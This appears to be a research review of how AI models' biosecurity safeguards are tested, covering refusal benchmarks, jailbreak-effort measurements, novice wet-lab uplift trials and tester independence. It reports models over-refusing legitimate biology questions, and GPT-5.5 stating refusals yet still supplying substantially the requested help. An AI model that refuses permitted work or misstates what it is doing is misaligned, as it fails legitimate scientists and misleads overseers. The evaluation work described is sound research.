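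SecureBio separates blocks by the system from refusals by the model, but its tests treat partial answers in opposite ways. In BioTIER, the group's refusal benchmark, Marshall and colleagues count a partial answer as an answer if it contains the kind of substantive content the user asked for. In its agentic tasks, SecureBio counts a response as a refusal if the model helps only partly and cites safety concerns. Each rule suits its purpose, since a refusal benchmark should be strict about disclosures and a capability test has to exclude attempts in which the model may have withheld help. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, leaves partial disclosures out of the refusal rate and reports them separately.

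The choice of rule can change the refusal rate a lot. Suppose a model gets 100 hazardous prompts, declines 30, partly answers 20 while citing safety, and answers the other 50 in full. Its refusal rate is 30% under BioTIER's rule, 50% under the rule for agentic tasks, and 37.5% (30 out of 80) under the chemistry benchmark's rule, which leaves out the partial answers.

AI models usually do the grading. The three models on BioTIER's jury reached consensus on about 96% of the responses they graded, which suggests the grading is consistent. But the jury checks only whether a response contains the information requested. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific misuse, argues that automated graders lack specialist knowledge and rely on superficial cues, so their harm scores can be far from the real risk. This is a smaller problem for BioTIER, which doesn't score harm.

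### BioTIER's two rates

BioTIER divides its 542 prompts into 398 that a model should refuse for general users and 144 that it should answer. This gives two rates, which SecureBio calls safety and usability:

- Safety rate = refusals of the 398 hazardous prompts ÷ all responses to those prompts
- Usability rate = answers to the 144 permitted prompts ÷ all responses to those prompts

A single combined score would be misleading, because a model that refused everything would handle 398 of the 542 prompts (73%) correctly but be useless to a biologist.

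Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers in 2026. Safety rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1, an older open-weight model, to 96.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best open-weight model reached 47.1%. The developer is only a rough guide to a model's safety rate, since eight Claude configurations scored above 90% but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 41.1%. Usability rates varied much less, and most models answered over 98% of the permitted prompts.

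A model with a high average safety rate can still fail on a particular topic. One topic, which the paper does not name, accounted for 42% to 45% of the hazardous prompts that the four strictest models wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that topic. On that topic, a model with a 96% overall safety rate may be hardly any safer than one with a 50% rate.

The rates also change quickly. On 2 July, only weeks after the first run, Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models with the same prompts and grading.

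| Model | Safety rate, first run (May) | Safety rate, 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

GPT-5.5 had a much higher refusal rate than Gemini 3.1 Pro in May but a much lower one in July. Google seems to have changed its filtering, because none of Gemini's refusals came from the interface in the first run and almost all of them did in the second. Usability rates changed by only about two points. A published refusal rate therefore needs a date, and a rate measured before launch may not describe the product well a few months later.

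### Scores with missing answers

Refusals also affect capability scores. The raw score is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly, and the refusal-corrected score leaves out the questions it refused.

If a model refuses 35 of 100 test questions and gets 42 right, its raw score is 42%. Its refusal-corrected score, which counts only the 65 questions it answered, is 64.6%. Neither is necessarily its true accuracy, meaning what it would have scored if it had answered every question. That could be anywhere from 42%, if it would have got all 35 refused questions wrong, to 77%, if it would have got them all right.

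The width of that range always equals the refusal rate. If a model refuses 5% of a test, the range is five points wide, which is tolerable for most purposes. If it refuses 90%, the corrected score may look precise but is close to worthless as an estimate for the whole test.

A tester can also replace refusals with another model's answers. *onepot-Bench 0* gives Claude Fable 5 a strict score, in which refusals count as wrong, and a second score in which Claude Opus 5 answers the questions Fable 5 refused. The second score is useful to a chemist who can switch between the two models, but it doesn't measure how well Fable 5 could have answered the questions it refused.

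### GPT-5.5 and Opus 4

SecureBio's April 2026 assessment of GPT-5.5 shows how much refusals depend on the test. OpenAI had switched off the biological filter, so every refusal came from the model itself. The table gives the refusal rates SecureBio reported, along with those of some earlier models.

| Test | GPT-5.5, filter off | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | None | – |
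| Molecular biology | None | Claude Opus 4: over half |
| High-concern human pathogens | 0.1% | Claude Opus 4: over 90%; GPT-5.4: 35% |
| Rare expertise (World Class Biology) | 4.9% | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4: about 16% |
| Agentic task on DNA order screening | 23%, partly or completely | – |

GPT-5.5 refused much more often on the DNA-screening task, which is openly about getting around a security measure, than on the virology test. The likelier explanation for the virology result is that the test leaves out overtly hazardous material, giving the model less reason to refuse, rather than that the model had no biological safeguards of its own.

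Opus 4 is the extreme case, having answered less than a tenth of the pathogen questions. Its accuracy on those was higher than the 64.7% GPT-5.5 scored on almost the whole test, so a refusal-corrected ranking puts Opus 4 ahead. Had Opus 4 answered every question, its accuracy could in principle have been anywhere in a range more than 90 points wide. SecureBio puts a warning sign beside scores like this on its chart.

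The two models' refusal rates aren't a fair comparison of their training either. Anthropic released Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, and a classifier, rather than the model itself, may have caused many of its refusals. GPT-5.5 would presumably also have refused more with its filter on.

Lower refusal rates can still change how models rank. On the rare-expertise test, GPT-5.2 Pro had a refusal-corrected score of 63.2%, ten points above the 53.2% that SecureBio gives for GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.2 Pro refused about 16% of the questions, and counting those as wrong would lower its score to roughly 53%, removing most of its lead.

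In agentic tasks, GPT-5.5 often kept helping after it refused. When it refused the DNA-screening task, it still typically submitted a partly correct answer. On the planning task in ABLE, the protein-design test, it stated a refusal in every run, but in many of those runs it then researched an "alternative" plan that met many of the criteria for the original one.

SecureBio could see from the scores that GPT-5.5 sometimes helped in runs where it had stated a refusal. If refused runs always earned zero, a model that refused 80% of its runs could score at most 20%. On several ABLE tasks, GPT-5.5's raw score exceeded the maximum implied by its refusal rate. The refusal-corrected score misses this effect because it excludes every run with a refusal statement, including those in which the model went on to finish the task. The raw score is therefore the better estimate of what users would actually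 get in this case.

Some of this may be reasonable behaviour. OpenAI's models often redirect a user to a safer version of a request, which may be useful to a vaccine researcher. But if the safer version has the same answer as the dangerous one, redirecting the user still reveals that answer. In one case, the model declined to recommend a design tool for a dual-use purpose, then named tools for harmless purposes, including some that were correct answers to the original question.

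### DualChem

DualChem, Scale AI's set of 600 chemistry questions, tests how models respond when a question's purpose is unclear. It resulted from a research agreement that Scale signed with the US center in February 2025. Government specialists helped choose the kinds of questions to include, and chemists wrote the questions. FedScoop reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject.

*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports Scale's tests of more than 30 frontier models. The models answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best answered about 67% correctly. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry improved from about 32% to about 48% with a model's help, so the answers were of some practical use.

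Models often identified a question as potentially dual-use and then answered it anyway. Across models, identifying a risk was only weakly linked to refusing to help. The models' ratings of how serious a question was also agreed poorly with those of human experts.

A high answer rate on this benchmark may be appropriate, because its questions are deliberately ambiguous and a legitimate chemist could have asked any of them. Sehwag gave FedScoop the example of a question about how to synthesise a protein, where a model that refused would be of little use. A model might identify a question as dual-use and still reasonably answer it because the benefit outweighs the risk.

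A model that weighs risk against benefit should refuse more often as the risk grows and the benefit shrinks. Sehwag, who leads research at Scale, told FedScoop that her team expected this pattern but did not find it. This is the study's most worrying result because it suggests that the models did not weigh risk against benefit consistently. It also means developers can't assume that a model that is good at spotting dangerous questions will be good at refusing them.

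Sehwag concludes that refusals alone may be insufficient protection in ambiguous cases. That seems right, though neither a filter nor a trained refusal can distinguish a chemist from an attacker when both would word the question the same way. Checking users' identities or their earlier requests might help more than judging each question better.

### The effort needed to defeat a safeguard

BioTIER and DualChem use ordinary prompts that don't try to bypass a model's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak searches measure how long an expert takes to bypass them. That time rose about 40-fold, from 10 minutes to more than seven hours, between two systems released six months apart. The institute still got past the safeguards of both, as it did with every other system it had tested by the end of 2025.

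The increase is real progress, but the 40-fold figure is less exact than it sounds. It compares two unnamed systems, and the first took little time to break because a weakness was already public. If that system had taken an hour to break, the increase would have been about sevenfold, even with no change in the second system.

Seven hours is also the time needed to find a universal attack, which can then be reused to get more hazardous answers until the developer notices. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the prohibited information its attacks extracted was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would have supplied.

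However, the institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to get past safeguards. A long attack also gives a developer more chance to notice the attempts and ban the account, and some companies pay outsiders to report weaknesses so that developers can fix them. Safeguards that eventually fail can still delay attackers. The institute describes an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know that a capability is coming and attackers can't yet use it cheaply.

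Safeguards have improved unevenly. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, and the institute often found it much easier to get models to comply with other kinds of harmful request. Even within one area, some systems answered certain malicious requests without any attack on their safeguards. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that compliance may not indicate risk, because measuring it doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

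### What a high refusal rate is evidence for

People who treat refusal rates as evidence of safety argue that a model has to give a substantive answer before it can help an attacker, and that many would-be attackers may be neither skilled nor persistent. The gap between 5.6% and 96.4% on the same prompts is far too large to dismiss as a quirk of the test. Refusal tests also lead to repairs, as happened after SecureBio found the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra.

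Sceptics reply that the tests record how a model behaves on known prompts from cooperative testers. BioTIER doesn't test deliberate attacks, conversations longer than one message, or other languages. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a high safety rate could still be vulnerable to all of these. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safeguards, measures deliberate attacks separately. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives Google's Gemini 4 Neon a 6.2% failure rate per attempt on biological misuse.

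Developers can use BioTIER before release, which helps them find gaps but also lets them train a model to refuse those particular prompts. SecureBio keeps some prompts private to detect this. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on the test without improving in general. Scale sells evaluations and has an interest in private ones, but the problem is well known.

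The number of prompts in a test also limits what its results can show. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of refusing all 300 prompts in a test. A perfect result on 300 prompts is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, a service that received 10,000 hazardous requests would answer about 100 of them.

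Even that calculation is generous, because it assumes that the prompts are a random sample of what attackers would ask, and specialists wrote them. It also requires 300 different prompts. Asking 30 prompts ten times each would produce just as many refusals but much weaker evidence, since a model that has refused a prompt once will usually refuse it again.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Scale AI and SecureBio, offers a rough check on how safeguards work outside a refusal benchmark. The study gave biology novices access to several models and let them spend hours on difficult problems. Despite the safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to dual-use work. This figure is self-reported, the models are now old, and much dual-use information is harmless for most people to have. Still, it is some evidence against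 the assumption that trained refusals and filters hinder beginners much.

How much one model's refusals achieve also depends on what other models will answer. Only 10 of BioTIER's 398 hazardous prompts were consistently refused by all 52 models, and the least strict model answered 379. Marshall and colleagues conclude that a leading model's 96% refusal rate matters far less if a comparably capable model refuses only 6%.

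That argument depends heavily on the models being "comparably capable." DeepSeek-V3.1 is well behind the frontier, and its answers aren't necessarily good just because it gives them. A strict policy on the most capable models can therefore still keep the best help away from attackers, at least until more permissive models catch up.

A low refusal rate is good evidence of a weak safeguard, because people can misuse the model just by asking. A high rate is much weaker evidence of a strong safeguard, because it shows only that the model refused most plain requests on the topics tested, at the time of the test. The time an expert needs to bypass the safeguard is a better guide to how well it resists attack.

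### The cost to legitimate biologists

Almost everyone who asks a model about biology has a legitimate reason, so even a small rate of mistaken refusals affects many people. Suppose that one biology question in 10,000 comes from someone who means harm, and that a safeguard stops 95% of those questions and 5% of the rest. It would stop more than 500 legitimate questions for each harmful one. Preventing a catastrophe may justify those mistaken refusals, but a safety rate alone doesn't include them.

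The strictest models tend to refuse the most permitted prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest safety rate in the BioTIER study, answered only 76.3% of them, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. Marshall and colleagues found that the mistaken refusals clustered around borderline topics, such as general questions about virology or biosafety. They argue that the models are too strict about these topics rather than about biology as a whole, but such topics may make up most of a working virologist's job.

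Anthropic's models were also more likely than other developers' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. A student who wants to understand why a pathogen is dangerous is more likely to encounter this kind of refusal than a refusal to give laboratory instructions. The problem also appears outside biology benchmarks. On the ordinary chemistry tasks in *onepot-Bench 0*, the great majority of Claude Fable 5's refusals were in the tier on biologics, which are medicines made from biological molecules.

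BioTIER's usability rate understates how much refusals hinder specialists, because it counts only the 144 permitted prompts. The 398 hazardous prompts include the 149 dual-use ones that, in Marshall and colleagues' view, verified scientists should be able to discuss. These cover tasks such as measuring the amount of a pathogen in a sample, which infectious disease laboratories have to do. A model with a perfect safety rate refuses all 149, so a virologist with an ordinary account gets no help with them.

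A model can become safer without becoming much less useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro's safety rate rose by 28 points between the two runs, while its usability rate barely moved. This is encouraging, but Gemini started from a low level and may have had easy improvements available. Going from 74% to 95% could be harder because the remaining prompts are likely to include more that resemble legitimate research.

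Marshall and colleagues would give verified scientists access to the dual-use tier under their institutions' supervision, and keep the most dangerous tier closed to nearly everyone. OpenAI already does something similar with GPT-Rosalind-6, its biology model for approved organisations. Such access is hard to manage in practice because scientists may share their login details, institutions differ in how closely they supervise staff, and an identity check can confirm who someone is but not what they intend to do.

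Separate access for scientists would also complicate refusal testing. The correct refusal rate for the same model would differ between the public and an approved laboratory, and a tester with only one kind of account could measure the model's refusals only for that kind of user.

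## Whether capability scores predict real-world harm

Refusing a question protects people only if the answer would have helped someone hurt them. Testers mostly judge that from capability scores, and specialists disagree about how much anyone can conclude from those scores. Turner, who has worked in or near biodefence for about 15 years, addresses this question in a 2026 preprint.

### The sceptics' case

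One complaint is that the tests are too easy for current models. In June 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI reviewed the biological evaluations of eight AI companies. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and models already scored close to full marks on most of the public ones. A test on which every new model does well can't show which model is more dangerous, or whether full marks are close to the level at which a model becomes useful to an attacker. Ho and Berg consider a low score good evidence that a model adds little risk, but find a high score hard to interpret.

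Many questions also poorly reflect the work an attacker would do. In ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench, a model has to find an error that the question-writers inserted into a published protocol, but an attacker could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg compare the questions in another popular benchmark, WMDP, to a science quiz. They think the Virology Capabilities Test is much more informative than either, though it is still a written test.

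Sceptics particularly emphasise hands-on tacit knowledge, such as how to keep cells free of contamination or notice that a culture looks unhealthy. Multiple-choice questions generally don't test these skills.

An attacker also needs a laboratory. Virologists quoted by Epoch AI describe the facilities for making synthetic viruses as "expensive to assemble and operate, and difficult to acquire without being noticed". Benchmark scores don't account for access to such a laboratory or for the weeks or months a project takes. They also don't measure how many people want to cause an epidemic, or how many of them would continue after repeated failed experiments.

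Developers' own trials with human participants could fill part of the gap, but outsiders often can't interpret them. For Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's levels of concern was five times the performance of people with only the internet, who scored 25%. Ho and Berg point out that this seems to require a score of 125%, but they couldn't tell whether such a score was possible because Anthropic hadn't published the scale.

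*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the available studies and found them immature and often speculative. It concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. The paper was first released in December 2024, so that conclusion applies to models now several generations old, though its criticism of the thin evidence is less dated.

The sceptics' case has weaknesses too. Many people already have access to a suitable laboratory, and virologists don't seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles. Ho and Berg themselves thought the tests made AI-assisted bioweapons plausible but didn't prove them possible. They also thought Anthropic was largely right to tighten its safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

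Benchmark saturation is also incomplete. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks were no longer informative, but that a harder group still separated the models. Recent gains were concentrated in those harder tasks. In theory, these tasks matter more for real-world risk, but testing that requires human participants.

### From a score to an outbreak

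A model's knowledge can contribute to an attack only if someone gets it out of the model, makes the biology work in a wet lab (a laboratory where people handle biological materials) and then uses the product to hurt people. The table shows which kind of study is relevant to each step.

| Step | Studies that bear on it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives correct answers | Benchmarks and agentic tasks | No human user |
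| A person gets useful help from the model | Trials with written plans or computer tasks | Nobody touches a pipette |
| The person completes the laboratory work | Randomised trials in a wet lab | Slow, costly, and limited to safe substitutes for the real task |
| The work leads to harm | Forecasts, records of misuse, intelligence | No ethical experiment is possible |

Most public data cover models' answers. There is much less evidence on completed laboratory work, and most of it comes from a single trial.

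### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial that the research nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Earlier public laboratory trials were short or had at most ten participants. This one had 153 novices, most of them undergraduates. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they were assigned to a group.

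The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a virus that can't replicate by itself, and measuring RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the core series of tasks, which modelled how to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

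Staff set goals but gave no protocols, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance, so they couldn't choose a more striking one afterwards.

The headline comparison was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). Because only nine people succeeded, a small change could reverse the result. If two more people in the model group had succeeded, that group would have been ahead, at 7.8%. The ratio of the model group's rate to the internet-only rate was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting success to about a quarter of the internet-only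 rate or raising it to more than two and a half times that rate.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, far higher than the actual rates. Specialists and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the separate tasks.

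| Task | Models and internet | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The cell culture difference came closest (P = 0.059), and the model group also succeeded at that task about six days earlier and with fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the cell culture difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%).

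Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks in a Bayesian model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to AI models raised success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. This analysis was post hoc, so it deserves less trust than the registered outcome. The group with AI access was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because people who fail an early step can't reach the later ones.

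The trial gives little evidence that gains on individual tasks compound. If the three core tasks were independent and each became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the chance of completing all three would almost triple (1.42³ ≈ 2.9). In the pooled analysis, the estimated gain for the whole core sequence was a factor of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give these novices a very large benefit, but weak evidence that they gave none. It was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others, as Ho and Berg had warned any wet-lab study might be. Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified. But participants had only eight weeks, couldn't study at home, and presumably cared less about success than a committed attacker would. Hong and colleagues caution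 against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

The participants may not have got the best out of the models either. Four in ten of those with models never uploaded an image, though a photograph is an obvious way to ask what went wrong with an experiment. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, the people with models came to see them as less helpful, while the people without became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

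### The advice the novices got

Some people took the trial as confirmation that manual skill was the real obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans checked this against the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis published in November 2026. They concentrated on the cloning task. Before starting the lab work for that task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable method for joining them. This part was purely computational, so a model should have been especially useful.

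In the model group, 29 of the 77 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them finished the task, a success rate at the bench of 41%. The original coding implied a rate of about half that, 21% (12 out of 56), because it counted everyone who requested the right materials, which was 56 of the 60 people who requested any. Many participants had requested several pieces of DNA, with the right ones among them. According to the notebooks, only 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt, and four of those used the wrong method.

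The people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the lab, so the others might not have done as well even with a correct plan. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know. Still, more than half of the people who requested materials had no workable plan in their final attempt, so they would have failed regardless of their manual skill.

The models were partly responsible, because they frequently produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, as Hong and colleagues had noticed. This weakens the sceptics' argument, since developers can correct a model's mistakes much more easily than they can teach a stranger laboratory technique. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the models of 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and the older models performed much worse on poorly written questions. They expect a new trial could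 find a larger benefit.

Hong and colleagues selected the models partly for their scores on a cloning benchmark, yet the models often gave novices wrong advice about cloning. The UK AI Security Institute's agentic design task came closer to predicting this problem, since models struggled to assemble the parts of a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA, in the right order. This is only one example, but it suggests that a test resembling the whole job may be a better guide than questions about it.

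### Larger effects in writing and on screen

Studies that don't involve laboratory work have found much bigger benefits. In a UK AISI study, non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol compared with those without them.

The odds ratio of 4.7 compares odds rather than success rates, and UK AISI doesn't report the underlying rates, so readers can't tell how much the share of people who succeeded rose. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, the ratio would imply about 34% with models. If half of the internet group had succeeded, it would imply about 82%, only 1.6 times the internet group's rate. Even at 2.8, the bottom of the confidence interval, the effect on writing is substantial.

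The best models of 2025 far outscored specialists on UK AISI's troubleshooting test, but this test resembles laboratory work less closely. The models answered written questions, so no novice had to notice the problem, describe it accurately or act on the advice.

UK AISI says that models' skill carries over to lab work. In its internal studies, novices succeeded at hard wet-lab tasks when they had a model, and those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. This could be the most important evidence, but UK AISI hasn't published the number of participants or their success rates. It also doesn't mention a comparison group, and without one, readers can't know how many of the novices would have succeeded with a search engine.

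*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) is the largest public study using computer-based tasks. It compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed specialists with internet access on three of the four task sets the specialists had taken.

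Scale AI summarizes the study as showing that a model can in some cases replace years of training. A critical commentary, *Novice Uplift?*, stresses the absolute scores, which were about 5% without models and 17% with them. Both descriptions are fair. The questions are hard enough that specialists also get most of them wrong, so a novice who beats a specialist on them isn't necessarily competent.

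Models working alone often did better than novices using them, as happened on the Virology Capabilities Test. A model's benchmark score can therefore overstate how much it would help a novice, even on tasks done entirely on a computer.

### Where the studies conflict

Most of the apparent contradiction comes from comparing different things.

| Study | What people did | Result with models |
|---|---|---|
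| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory work over eight weeks | 5.2% completed the core sequence, against 6.6% with the internet alone |
| UK AI Security Institute, protocols | Wrote a protocol | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible one |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answered questions and did computer tasks | About 17% correct, against 5% |
| UK AI Security Institute, troubleshooting | Nothing, since the models answered alone | Almost 90% above the specialists' score |

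All four results could be correct, because a novice could write a much better protocol with a model's help and still ruin the experiment. The benefit of using a model seems to shrink as people have to do more with its answers. But the studies used different models and participants, so nobody can say how much of the difference in their results comes from the move to the laboratory.

The two studies differ more on whether people who used models heavily did better. UK AISI found that they did. Hong and colleagues found no significant relationship in the cell culture task, the only one with enough successes to check. Their estimate was in the same direction as UK AISI's, with an odds ratio of 1.39 and an interval of 0.71 to 2.73, so the two results are less contradictory than they seem. Neither proves that using a model more causes success, because persistent people may both ask more questions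 and repeat more experiments.

The importance of manual skill is less clear, but the trial's results fit badly with the simple version of the sceptics' argument, that models supply knowledge while manual skill remains the main obstacle. If that were right, models should have helped most with the computational part of cloning and least with cell culture, which depends on clean technique and a trained eye. Instead, the model group had its clearest advantage in cell culture and did slightly worse than the internet group in cloning. More than half of the people with only the internet also succeeded at cell culture, so the skill may be easier to pick up from videos than the experts had assumed. Manual skill may still matter, since few people in either group managed to produce the virus.

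### From the laboratory to harm

Even with a clear laboratory result, estimating real-world harm would require judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

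It makes sense for the second number to be smaller, because helping novices affects only part of the risk. For example, if novices accounted for a quarter of the original risk and everything else stayed the same, a fivefold increase in their success would double the total (0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2). The real shares are unknown, and the same forecasters' colleagues had overestimated the trial's success rates, so the forecast is a rough guide at best. The respondents' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, which suggests that such trials can at least narrow the disagreement.

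Records of real use offer another kind of evidence. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic that September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. These cases don't show that anyone was building a weapon, but they involved scientists, whereas the largest trials have studied novices. Someone with bench skills and a laboratory already has more of the things that sceptics say a model can't provide, and can more easily spot a wrong answer. Low uplift for novices therefore wouldn't rule out a serious risk from experienced users.

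### The trial that is missing

By October 2026, nobody appears to have published a wet-lab trial of novices using that year's models. Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as future work on 6 November. The best evidence on laboratory work therefore covers models more than a year old, not the new ones whose benchmark scores worry people.

A useful new trial would compare novices using current models, with refusals and filters removed, against novices using only the internet. It would keep Active Site's random assignment, blind assessment and safe substitute tasks. A third group with much more practice using models could show whether the 2025 participants did poorly because they didn't know how to prompt them. Including participants with some laboratory experience would make the results more relevant to the most likely attackers, and Active Site mentions doctoral students as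 a possible extension.

The trial would also have to be bigger. By a standard calculation, it would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Active Site had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to 13.2%. Measuring progress through the individual steps would require fewer people, but partial progress is a weaker sign of danger than completing the whole sequence.

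If novices with current models completed the task several times as often as other novices, high benchmark scores should be taken much more seriously as a warning. The opposite result would be most informative if the researchers also checked the conversations. It would strongly support the sceptics if novices failed despite getting correct advice, but if they failed because the advice was wrong, it would mainly show that the models needed another year of development.

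Staff for a larger trial are harder to find than money. METR (2026), whose researcher Luca Righetti was a senior author of the first trial, puts that trial's cost at $1.9 million, which is more than the estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test but less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, a trial with 640 people would cost about $8 million. The first trial also took four people's full attention for over a year. METR suggests that AI companies could pool the funding or that government institutes could run the trials.

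Active Site says it is committed to repeating its study and already has the methods. UK AISI is another plausible organiser. According to RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, the institute commissioned a randomised trial with 157 participants that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. That trial studied cyber attacks and needed no biological laboratory, but it shows that a government institute can organise a study of this size. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab could be well suited to host a biological trial. Hindustan Times reports that the lab's purposes include making sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Its public funding alone would cover the cost of the trial many times over.

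Anyone who runs a laboratory trial with novices will struggle to keep up with AI developers. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the middle of Active Site's trial, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session. Between trials, researchers could put the novices' saved questions to each new model and check whether the advice has improved. This would cost far less than another eight-week laboratory trial, but it couldn't show what novices would do with the better answers.

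## Who pays, who directs and who may publish

A bigger laboratory trial would cost millions of dollars, and whoever paid for it might care a lot about the result. The same is true of most testing in this field. A tester is financially independent if nobody with a stake in the result can cut off its income. It also matters who appoints its leaders, who decides what it tests, and whether it needs permission to publish a finding that embarrasses a developer or a minister.

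Testers often have one of these kinds of independence without another. A government institute that takes no money from developers can still suddenly lose its director or its right to publish. The table shows how independent the main testers were in late 2026.

| Body | Money | Direction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| US center | Congress | Commerce Department, with growing White House involvement | The administration stopped its model assessments in June |
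| UK AISI | UK government | UK government | Frequent, but with few biology results on named models |
| SecureBio | Grants, licences to developers, government contracts | Its own management | Developers can ask it to cut business secrets, but not bad results |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | UK government, plus credits from OpenAI and Anthropic | Planned as an independent nonprofit | No rules announced in October |
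| Developers | Their own revenue and investors | Their own management | Each company decides |

### The US center in 2026

In June 2025, the Commerce Department gave the small US center an awkward mix of duties, since it had to judge American AI companies and also defend their interests abroad. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, its staff were to test American models for dangers such as biological weapons, serve as the industry's main point of contact in government, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology.

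CAISI's leadership trouble started in April 2026, when Collin Burns lost the director's job after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him once it realised he had worked for Anthropic. Having a former Anthropic researcher run tests of Anthropic's models is a reasonable concern, but the usual remedy is to keep such a person out of decisions about the old employer. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company.

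Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, took over within about a week. Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the center: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, summarising a report by The Information, attributes this to a senior Commerce Department official. If this is right, the White House was involved in running the center well before the public heard about it.

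In June the administration told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models. The order doesn't seem to be public, so outsiders know of it from press reports and the letters lawmakers wrote in response. Two people told Transformer that testing continued.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, was among the first to object. In a polite letter of 30 June, reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he supports the administration's efforts to protect critical infrastructure and asks only that it allow publication "to the extent possible". He wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross, which fits The Information's account of who was helping to run the center.

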